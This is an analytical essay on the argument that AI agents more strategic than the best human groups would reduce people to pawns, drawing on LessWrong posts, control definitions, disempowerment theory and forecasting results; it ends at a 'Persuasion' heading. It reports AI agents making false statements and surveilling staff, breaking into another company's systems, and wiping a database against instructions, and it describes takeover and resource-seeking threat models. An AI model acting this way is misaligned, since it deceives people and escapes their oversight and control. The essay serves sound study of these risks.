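# Losing control to AI agents: the argument that people would become pawns rather than players

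## The argument in five steps

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is the possibility that people create AI systems they can no longer direct or stop, and that those systems then make decisions people used to make for themselves. The worry is older than the computer. Today it is mainly about AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by acting on the world, rather than just answering a question or labeling a picture.

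In early 2025, a writer who posts as benwr published a compact version of the argument, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss the risks of AI. According to benwr (2025), humanity has "lost the game" once someone creates an agent that acts more effectively than the best groups of people, unless its goals suit human interests or people correctly understand its abilities and limit them. From then on, people would be "more like pawns than players". Later, once machines could do the physical work, people would probably lack what they need to survive.

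### Agents and actuators

Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, defines an agent in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as "an entity that perceives and acts". This definition is very broad, and his examples include people, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. He adds that in AI the word does not imply acting on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does.

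A definition of "agent" that includes thermostats must allow for degrees of agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities that a system can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning over time, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has several of these capacities to a small degree. A driverless taxi has more, since the passenger names only the destination and the taxi must work out the rest, including when to brake. The agents in benwr's argument have these capacities to a much greater degree than either.

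An actuator is anything an agent acts through. The taxi's actuators are its motor, brakes and steering. A piece of software may have only an email account, but it may be able to act physically through the people it emails.

One example is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs, a company that tests how autonomous AI systems behave in real settings, signed a three-year lease for the shop and put Luna in charge. It gave Luna a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras, according to Blooloop, a trade news site. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Because it could not stack shelves, it also posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and picked the staff. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says the company's operations have zero human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026)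 reported that two full-time employees do the shop's physical work, and that Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay.

In the argument's terms, those two employees are actuators, though they are also people with contracts, signed by the same company that supplied the credit card. An earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic had the same structure on a smaller scale. An agent ran a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad, and it had an email tool for requesting physical labour, which Andon Labs staff supplied.

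Luna falls far short of the agent benwr fears. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists false statements about the shop, surveillance of the staff and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated, so the details may be unreliable. Still, the shop separates choosing what happens from physically doing it, which a human manager usually combines, and the whole argument depends on that separation.

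### The steps

benwr does not number anything and covers most of this ground in a single paragraph. Spelled out, with one or two links that the post leaves implicit, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build an AI agent that is better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world, the kind of action in which leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen excel. benwr's name for it is a strategically superhuman agent.
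2. Such an agent is safe only if (a) its goals are compatible with human interests, or (b) people correctly model its capabilities and enforce limits on them.
3. Once an agent exists that meets neither condition, people stop deciding outcomes, although the agent may still make use of them.
4. People remain useful to the agent only until replacement actuators exist, meaning machines able to do the physical work for which it would otherwise need people.
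5. People are then probably without the resources they need to survive.

The whole argument is conditional. benwr writes "if there's a day" and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build an agent that fails both tests. A reader could accept all five steps and still expect that day never to come.

### What benwr asserts and what benwr argues for

Most of the reasoning in the post is about which threshold to watch. The steps get much less support, and they are different kinds of claims.

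Step 1 is that such agents are possible, which benwr mostly takes for granted. The post's one reason for expecting them is that strategic skill is useful to an agent in very many settings, so it could arise in many of them. benwr is especially afraid of deliberate efforts to build "CEO-bots, general-bots, and president-bots". This explains why people would try to build such agents, or might do so by accident, but it does not show that they would succeed. benwr separately claims that existential risks from AI (risks to the survival or the whole future of humanity) arrive no sooner than agents with human-level strategic ability, and probably soon after. The five steps do not need the "no sooner" part, since someone could accept all of them and still think that weaker systems are dangerous too.

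According to step 2, people stay in the game only if (a) or (b) holds, so if neither holds, they have lost. benwr does not claim that either condition is enough by itself. The step is partly a definition, because benwr proposes to say that people have lost as of a certain day, even if nothing visibly bad has happened by then. Nobody can refute a decision about how to use a word. But "lost" also implies a prediction that people could not recover afterwards, and only the later steps could justify that.

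Replying to a commenter, benwr counts an agent's resources and access as part of its strategic ability, so clever software confined to a laptop does not qualify as strategically superhuman. On that reading, no agent under tight enough limits does, and condition (b) amounts to keeping agents below the threshold in step 1. The condition fails whenever people underestimate what an agent can do with the access it already has.

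In step 3, benwr predicts that people "will be" more like pawns, without the "likely" that appears later in the same sentence, and gives no separate argument for this. Presumably the thought is that an agent able to outdo the best groups of people can outdo everybody. But the best-run company in the world does not decide what happens to all the others. The post lacks two premises the inference needs, that the agent's lead is large or growing and that people have no other AI systems on their side that come close to matching it.

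Step 4 assumes that replacement actuators will arrive; benwr writes "when", not "if". It also relies on an unstated claim about motive, that the agent keeps people supplied in the meantime because they are useful. benwr doesn't specify who builds the machines. The agent might arrange it, or people might build them for ordinary commercial reasons, in which case step 4 doesn't require anyone to plot.

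Step 5 is a claim of probability ("we'll likely be left"), and the post gives no mechanism for it. The argument would also need to show that the agent has some use for the land, energy and materials people live on, that its goals give it no sufficient reason to leave people enough, and that people cannot hold on to these resources. Russell supplies a version of the first premise. He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computational resources and to defend itself against interference, because both help with almost any objective. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. benwr may well have it in mind, but the post does not mention it.

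Each step depends on the ones before it, so doubts accumulate. Suppose a reader accepts that an agent failing both tests exists, and gives steps 3, 4 and 5 an 80 per cent probability each, provided the previous steps hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. (The 80 per cent is an illustration; benwr gives no numbers.) That would still be an appalling risk, but the outcome would be much less certain than the word "lost" suggests.

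### Why benwr rejects "AGI" and "superintelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as able as people across a very wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means one far more able than people. benwr objects that both terms, along with "transformative AI" and "full automation of the labor force", are deliberately neutral about which capabilities matter, which is a defect for someone who wants to know when humanity passes a point of no return.

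The danger could arrive before AGI does. benwr gives the example of an AI system that is worse than people at physically solving a Rubik's Cube, and so would not be AGI under many definitions. It could still pay or persuade a person to solve a cube whenever it needed one solved, so its clumsiness would barely limit it. The danger depends on the ability to get things done by any available means, including through people.

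At least a rudimentary market for this now exists. RentAHuman, a startup, connects AI agents with people who will do physical tasks for money. Semafor reported that the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, and that an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer after supplies ran low. It is doubtful how much of this is real demand from agents. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work for five dollars an hour and heard from no agents. When he applied for jobs himself, one turned out to be delivering flowers and marketing materials for an AI startup, which looks more like publicity than an agent needing physical help.

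Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might also, in principle, never lead to superhuman strategic skill. benwr points out that a very fast loop of this kind would learn about people almost entirely without dealing with them in real time. benwr does not find this outcome plausible, but the possibility shows that the two milestones are distinct. benwr concedes that an AGI better than the best human at everything is, by definition, better than the best human at strategy. That concession does not cover the threshold in step 1, which refers to the best *groups* of people, because a system could beat every individual and still lose to a well-organised government.

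benwr admits that "strategically superhuman" is as vague as the terms it replaces. It is also awkward to measure. Part of the skill in question is planning over years, and a direct test of that takes years. The gain is in relevance: the term picks out the ability that would let an agent prevail against human opposition, while a score averaged over many kinds of task might hide it.

### Butler, Turing and Wiener

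The idea about replacement actuators is the oldest in the chain. Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist, published it in June 1863 under the name Cellarius, in a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals because people kept improving whatever served them. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

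Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. Until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, he wrote, they were "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". This is a Victorian version of step 4. He allowed that such organs might come, since people had every interest in developing them and machinery already helped to make machinery, but he thought the day very remote. benwr's ending keeps Butler's reason for kindness and then takes the dependence away. That removes a protection but does not by itself supply a motive for harm, so step 5 needs premises of its own.

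Butler also reaches step 3 differently from benwr. In Butler's letter, more people each day spend their lives tending machines, without any single machine outwitting anyone. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. The letter is so mock-solemn (he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines") that it is hard to tell how far he meant any of it.

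Alan Turing moved the argument from mechanical power to intelligence. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". (Russell quotes this phrase, but his reference list credits a BBC talk from the same year.) Machines would not die, Turing said, and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. "At some stage therefore", he continued, one should expect them to take control, and he referred his audience to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing gave reasons for step 1 that benwr leaves out. But his "therefore" makes the same jump as step 3, from machines being more capable than people to machines ruling them.

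The clearest early version of step 2 is in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine no cleverer than people may still escape their control because it is too fast. By the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. An off switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. He concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire.

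That is close to benwr's two conditions, getting the purpose right or keeping the ability to intervene. But benwr's second condition also includes limits that people set beforehand, and Wiener's point about speed is a good reason to set them then.

Wiener was more cautious about step 1. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, but he thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long time, even if that level kept rising. For step 3, he compared the machine to a clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. The analogy works only if the machine, like the slave, has aims that differ from its owner's, so it depends on condition (a).

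The loss of resources in step 5 has no real counterpart in these texts. Turing went no further than the machines taking control. Wiener feared that a machine built to win a war game might sacrifice national survival for a victory on points, but that disaster would come from giving the machine the wrong goal, not from competition for land or energy. Butler thought that people would probably be better off domesticated.

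## What it means to be in control, and to be a pawn

Butler's domesticated people would live comfortably and have no say in what happened to them. Whether they would have lost control depends on the meaning of "control", which people who write about AI use in two senses.

In the narrow sense, control is about the relation between people and a particular machine. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The press release is about agents under evaluation at OpenAI that broke into another company's systems.

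*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) begins by defining control without mentioning AI, as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and "reliably achieve those goals". The definition excludes foregone conclusions, so nobody is in control of the sunrise, however much they want it to happen. It also excludes goals that only luck could deliver, such as winning the lottery.

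In this wide sense, people lose control when they can no longer decide what they want and reliably get it. An AI system can cause this without disobeying anyone or gaining control of anything itself. Chin and colleagues complain that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of what people care about, without making clear how. benwr's step 3 doesn't make this clear either.

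### What control requires

Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal the "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach it the "system". An entity can be a person, a company, a country or a sufficiently goal-directed AI. It needs four things to be in control, and it has less control if it lacks any one of them.

Being in control requires being able to set goals and to change them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport who refuses to consider a later flight may lose the whole holiday. An organisation can become similarly stuck if it spends so much on an AI system for one purpose that it cannot afford to change its goal.

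Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, in which each round of sensing picks up the results of the last action. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The vehicle had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its driving system failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or to predict her path, so the early detection did not prevent the crash.

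Even a working loop fails if its responses are too few or too weak. The range of responses has to match the range of disturbances, a principle that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), called the law of requisite variety. A heater can fail in a blizzard because it is too weak or because its owner has capped its output to save fuel. AI can cause this kind of failure by adding disturbances. Fake evidence takes much less work to generate than to check, so enough of it could overwhelm courts that cope well today. People would then have lost some of their control over the courts, even though no AI system would be in control of them.

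Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted company policy. But the goals do not have to be identical. A delivery company has no reason to care that one of its drivers also wants to learn the guitar, because that goal does not affect the company's own.

The last two requirements often conflict. A company that forbids its drivers to leave the planned route makes it harder for them to steal the parcels, but also to get around a closed road. Anyone who puts limits on an AI agent faces the same trade-off.

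Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on whose control and which goals are meant. If a driver steals a loaded truck, the driver controls where the parcels go. The company has lost control of that delivery, but it can still send replacements and stay in business, so it keeps control of its larger aims. A claim that "humanity loses control" therefore needs to specify which people and which goals it means.

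### Severity and persistence

An AI system that ignores an instruction might cause a nuisance or a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both preventing the system from doing more and halting what it has already started.

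Official definitions differ mainly on whether the loss of control must last. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European and UN panel definitions cover that case, but the Safety Report's does not, because people regained control easily. When benwr says humanity has "lost", he or she means something much closer to the Safety Report's definition.

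A failure's severity also depends on where the system works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three relevant features of the system's environment: how critical the processes it deals with are, what it can access (the internet, cloud computing, other software), and what it has permission to do.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They sort events into three grades. A "deviation" does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control means extinction. To put the scenarios on a graph, they convert dollars into a score:

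score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and damage of $550 trillion scores 100, the top of the scale. The last 38 points cover a nearly 400,000-fold difference in damage.

They use the same dollar estimate for both axes, however, so every scenario gets equal scores for severity and persistence, even when the two differ. They defend this as roughly right for the 12 scenarios they plotted, but it isn't right in general. An agent might black out half a continent for an afternoon before engineers stopped it, while a program that copied itself from computer to computer might be impossible to remove but do little except waste electricity.

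A bigger limitation for benwr's argument is that Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. Dollars would be a poor measure of it anyway, because an economy run by AI systems could grow quickly while people lost all influence over it.

### Players, pawns and bystanders

benwr does not define "player" or "pawn". A workable definition is that a player's choices help decide an outcome, while a pawn's movements serve someone else's choices. Both terms are relative to an outcome. The two employees who stock the shelves at Andon Market do not choose what the shop sells, but they presumably choose where to live and how to vote. A person can also be neither, if the players simply ignore them.

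Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment that make this more precise.

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over someone, where power over a person is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the team without dominating it, because the team consents and the coach uses the power for its benefit.
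- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's power to do things, above all to build a good life, with food, shelter and social connections.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

benwr's pawns suffer disenfranchisement, which stops them being players, and domination, which makes them instruments of somebody else's plan. Incapacitation arrives only in step 5, when people lack what they need to survive. The three do not have to come together. Bales points out that an AI system could direct human labour simply by becoming rich and hiring people, which might leave their daily lives no worse or even improve them. He also notes that a sufficiently advanced system might have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance, and so little reason to seek power over people. In that case people could lose their influence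 without becoming pawns, and bystander would be a better word.

Bales also argues that people don't necessarily become powerless when AI becomes powerful. Domination always has a victim, but one party can gain the power to do things without taking it from another. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may get rich and leave everyone else better able to live as they wish. So an agent's growing abilities don't by themselves turn people into pawns, but they do if, for instance, the agent takes resources that people depend on or uses its abilities to gain power over them.

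### Four test cases

An aircraft passenger has no control in the narrow sense, because she cannot direct, constrain or stop the pilot. She still has plenty in the wide sense, since she chose the destination and will very probably arrive. If hijackers take over, she becomes a pawn because the flight now serves their purposes rather than hers, although her access to the cockpit has not changed. Before that, she was a player without controlling the aircraft, because she could rely on a pilot with suitable goals, and on an airline, regulators and courts that gave her good reason to expect such a pilot.

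The wiped database is a similar case. Its owner lost control of an AI system, briefly, and remained a player throughout.

A shareholder who hires a manager can keep formal control and still become a pawn. She gives up the daily decisions on purpose, but she remains a player as long as she can sense, decide and intervene, which here means reading honest accounts, voting on them and replacing the manager. If all her information comes from the manager, her vote still counts in law, but he decides what she believes when she casts it. If he is also so much better than any replacement that firing him would ruin the company, she will probably approve whatever he proposes, and he can use her money and her signature for his own plans.

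Suppose a guardian houses, feeds and protects an adult ward, and makes every important decision in the ward's interest. The ward is not a player, but isn't exactly a pawn either, since the decisions serve the ward. Whether this is domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales mentions the view that power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. On that view, the guardian does not dominate the ward. He also mentions a stricter concern, that the holder *could* act against the person's interests or ignore them. Treating the ward well would then not be enough, and somebody would have to be able to hold the guardian to account.

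Butler's domesticated people are wards of this kind, and so are people living under an agent that satisfies benwr's condition (a) and makes all the decisions itself. Under benwr's criterion, they would not have lost unless making their own decisions is one of the human interests that the agent's goals have to respect.

The ward example also shows a weakness in the wide definition. Chin and colleagues count an entity as in control if it sets only plausible goals and has the means to reach them reliably. A ward who has learned to want only what the guardian allows would therefore count as being in control. They treat a drift towards worse goals as a failure, but only when it threatens some higher goal, and the ward's higher goals may have narrowed too.

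The last case is a chess variant from *The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong. An AI plays White, and a person and a second AI play Black together. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. She may also pass. Otherwise her AI partner makes the move, and it can move any piece, including the queen. In a game of 40 moves per side, she can expect six or seven turns. The die represents how much faster AI systems act than people.

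Suppose she tells her partner to put winning above everything else. If she plays much worse than it does, the partner may do best by arranging its pieces so that the queen can hardly move. She still formally controls the queen, since she can choose any legal move for it, and her side may well win. But in practice she has lost most of her control, even though her partner has no hostile aim and is doing exactly what she told it to do.

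One commenter replied that the problem is a bad instruction. She evidently wants to play as well as to win, and a partner that really shared her goals would sacrifice some chance of winning to let her. That seems right, but the rules don't let her correct the instruction. If she decides halfway through that she would rather have a draw, she can only make an occasional move with a queen that her partner has already planned around. Her side may well reach the goal she set, but she cannot set another, so she is in control of winning and a pawn in everything else.

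The commenter also noticed that she has some leverage, because she can threaten to play badly unless she gets more say. Her partner could neutralise her by giving up the use of the queen, but would then be at a serious disadvantage against an opponent with no such handicap. This leverage lasts only while the partner needs the queen. benwr expects people to be in much the same position until there are actuators to replace them.

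The post also cites Ashby's law as a reason to expect limits on human control over more capable systems. Another comment asks how that follows, and gives a simple version of the law. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and, for any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. A regulator with R responses can then at best narrow the possible outcomes to D/R. With 60 disturbances and 6 responses, at least 10 outcomes remain. The law limits human control over an AI system only if the system's moves count as disturbances, meaning they push the world away from what people want. A partner with compatible goals can have far more moves than the person and still help.

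### Whether people ever had control

Some writers reply that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. Chin and colleagues attribute this view to Lee (2021) and discuss a related one from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, not command it, and should do so in ways that suit its logic. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without commanding each sheep. If that doesn't count as control, it is hard to describe the difference between a government that can usually steer its economy and one that can't.

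I think this answer works for governments and companies, but less well for humanity as a whole. No body sets goals for the species, and most people have almost no say over wars, prices or the climate. But benwr's argument requires much less than a unified humanity. Bales counts humanity as disenfranchised only to the extent that people lack influence, and even the whims of a single human dictator would be human influence. By that standard, humanity has influence to lose, although most individuals hold very little of it. For someone with no political voice, the change from human to AI rulers might at first make little difference. Bales adds that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control, so disempowerment need not always be bad.

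### Whether control over other agents is good

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) questions the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. In Chin and colleagues' summary, he argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI systems may also be bad. Vacek (2023) replies that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

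Nyholm's objection applies to control in the narrow sense. People can remain players without owning the other players, since they already set and achieve goals alongside millions of others whom they do not command. Chin and colleagues say that their framework does not require people to control AI systems. But living alongside other people works partly because nobody is vastly more powerful than everyone else together, and because institutions restrain those who try to be. An agent that outdoes the best groups of people might remove both protections. Until somebody can verify that such an agent's goals are compatible with human interests, Vacek's middle position seems better, with limits strong enough to keep people from becoming pawns but short of total command. The moral harm of those limits depends on whether the system has interests of its own, and the comparison with slavery fails if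 it has none.

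## Agents that act more effectively than the best groups of people

benwr's first step is that people can build an AI agent better than the best groups of people at strategic action. How close anyone has come depends on what that phrase covers. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* lists three abilities that strategic action currently takes:

- predicting the world in some broad domain, and especially predicting what individuals and groups of people will do;
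- social skill, which includes persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions;
- making robust plans and acquiring resources over years, while adjusting the plans as circumstances change.

benwr says "at least", so the list may be incomplete. These are also situated skills, meaning that they depend on the agent's circumstances. An agent sealed inside a perfect simulation, with no effect on the world outside, has no strategic power at all, however well it reasons. A chess rating goes wherever the player goes. Strategic power in benwr's sense is more like a company's market position, which depends on its cash, contracts and rivals as well as on the people running it. The same program might be harmless with one set of passwords and strategically superhuman with another.

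### Small budgets and moving goalposts

One commenter on the post pointed out that humanity would presumably not have lost to an unsafe agent on a laptop with little money. benwr replied that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, but the commenter was unconvinced. The commenter guessed that even the most capable groups of people are not all that powerful without a lot of resources, and that an AI system with better strategy than people and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage", which is far short of beating everybody.

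"Better than the best groups" doesn't specify how much money the agent has or who opposes it. An agent that matches the best team on an equal budget would be like one more well-run company. An agent that could beat all the groups together would justify saying that people had lost control, but it is much harder to build. The first agent could grow into the second. Suppose an agent started with $10 million and doubled it every year. It would pass $10 billion in ten years, which would give rivals and regulators plenty of time to notice. If it doubled its money every three months, they would have two and a half years.

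Another commenter asked which people the agent has to outperform. If the comparison is with groups that use AI themselves, those groups improve as AI does, so AI might become arbitrarily powerful without any agent ever outperforming them. If the comparison is with today's groups, an agent could outperform them and still be weaker than the AI-assisted people around it, and it's hard to see why humanity would then have lost.

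benwr is happy for the bar to move. Human strategic capacity has always changed, for example when somebody invented crowdfunding. benwr also grants that people might, in principle, stay ahead of the agents indefinitely, but doesn't place much hope in this, because AI systems could use most of the same aids. The exceptions are aids that work on human biology, such as brain-computer interfaces or "superbabies".

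### Who can copy whom

benwr's word for this copying is "strategy-stealing", an idea that its best-known proponent used for nearly the opposite purpose. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, asked whether people could keep their share of influence in a world where some AI systems have goals unlike theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. The influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

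Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and AI systems with alien goals control 1 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as those systems, and each group could copy whatever the systems do. By symmetry, every group should expect to end up with as much as the AI systems get, so people would keep 99 per cent on average. For example, if the systems make shrewd investments, an AI system that works for people can make the same investments on their behalf.

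If people and AI agents can copy each other's methods, no one gains a lasting advantage from better methods, and the outcome depends mostly on the resources each starts with. An agent that starts with few resources could then remain a minor power even if it is an excellent strategist.

Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable default, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI systems without learning to make those systems work for them. Building such a system would then be a good strategy only for someone who shares whatever goals such systems happen to have, and nobody else could copy it.

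Other failures come from human frailty. An AI system that doesn't need a living body or a working ecosystem can threaten to release a plague, and people may have no equivalent threat. If a system serves whatever a particular person wants, a rival can attack it by changing that person's mind. A reckless minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything.

People also have other uses for their money. In one of Christiano's examples, AI systems start with 1 per cent of influence and put all their resources into gaining more, while people put in only a tenth of theirs. People then invest 9.9 units for every 1 the systems invest, so the systems' share of influence rises to about 9 per cent. He thinks a majority might recover this loss, for instance by taxing savers. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a harmful minority, because it can stop the minority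 instead.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on such posts, objected that because people make mistakes, an AI system that defers to its users' short-term wishes will do worse than one that plans freely, and may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for its users to understand. Christiano answered that he meant a broad wish, such as for the system to acquire flexible influence while leaving the user in control of it, rather than a detailed plan of the user's own. This helps only if the user can tell whether the system is fulfilling that wish. Another reader doubted the starting point, arguing that if people deploy AI systems without having learned to make them work for people, they may not hold 99 per cent of anything for long.

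So the assumption gives people real protection against a lone new agent if they already have trustworthy AI systems of similar ability. It gives them very little if the agent is far more capable than those systems, or if the systems share its goals.

### Whether intelligence gives power

Some critics doubt that a more intelligent agent would have much of an advantage at strategy. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that AI systems far more capable than people will exist and that some will pursue long-term goals, but they deny that these systems would beat people who have AI of their own. By a short-term goal, they mean one whose result somebody can judge on delivery, like a piece of software or the design of a bridge. A long-term goal, like raising a country's income over a generation, can't be judged reliably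 until somebody has tried it. They compare AI systems that have long-term goals with people aided by AI systems that have short-term ones, using the example of a firm run entirely by AI and a rival with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

Barak and Edelman argue mainly from the limits of prediction. An advanced weather model beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks at longer ranges and eventually disappears. If companies and countries are similarly chaotic, extra intelligence helps least with the long-range predictions that leaders need to set strategy. As support, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak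 and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a system gets its reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. It reaches the end with probability

(1 − p)^H

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step gets through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, but a company can't do the same after going bankrupt.

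The Swedish scores are weak evidence because they only compare people with each other, and people differ in ability far less than the AI agents in question would differ from people. The point about chaos is better, but it only limits long-range forecasts, which a strategist may not need. A general who learns of an enemy movement an hour early can win the battle without knowing how the war will end. benwr's third ability includes changing plans as situations change, and fast reactions help with that. One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman have to show that no elaborate strategy would give an AI system a large advantage, while the system has to find only one that does.

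Barak and Edelman's footnote on chess also counts against their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since the arrival of AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the person would have added nothing. If the same happens in business, a firm with a human chief executive will be at a disadvantage. They would answer that business is far less predictable than chess. The disagreement is then about whether the person on the team still contributes anything, which people could test.

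Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, also separate intelligence from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that people owe most of theirs to technology, so better AI can increase human power too. Current evidence bears on their predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

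### Forecasting

The closest thing to a match between a team of people and a team of bots was a tournament that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran in early 2026. It had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into a single team forecast, then did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

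The bot team scored −1.25 on a scale where zero means equal performance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals won narrowly, and the difference could easily be luck. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03. The professionals still looked stronger individually, since nine of the ten outscored every bot, though Metaculus considers that ranking less rigorous than the team result.

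AI forecasting systems kept improving over the summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a benchmark that draws some of its questions from prediction markets. On those market questions, one system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest between people and machines, on 5 September. Other AI systems came second and fifth. By comparison, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

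Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written before the summer Cup ended, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results and warns against concluding from them that AI systems equal human forecasters. The warning carries some weight because the author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. The Cup also ranks entrants individually, so winning it doesn't show that an AI system can beat an organised team.

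A more serious gap for a strategist is that most tournament questions are about what will happen, while someone choosing between plans needs to know what will happen *if* they choose each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls these conditional forecasts, and reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts consulted for the post thought AI systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may only pick up a correlation, when the strategist needs to know what the decision itself would cause.

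Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This suggests that skill still matters when predicting further into the future. It is unknown whether even greater skill would make useful predictions possible several years ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since matching people is not the same as outperforming them. But the gap between the two Metaculus teams almost disappeared in about a year.

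### Persuasion

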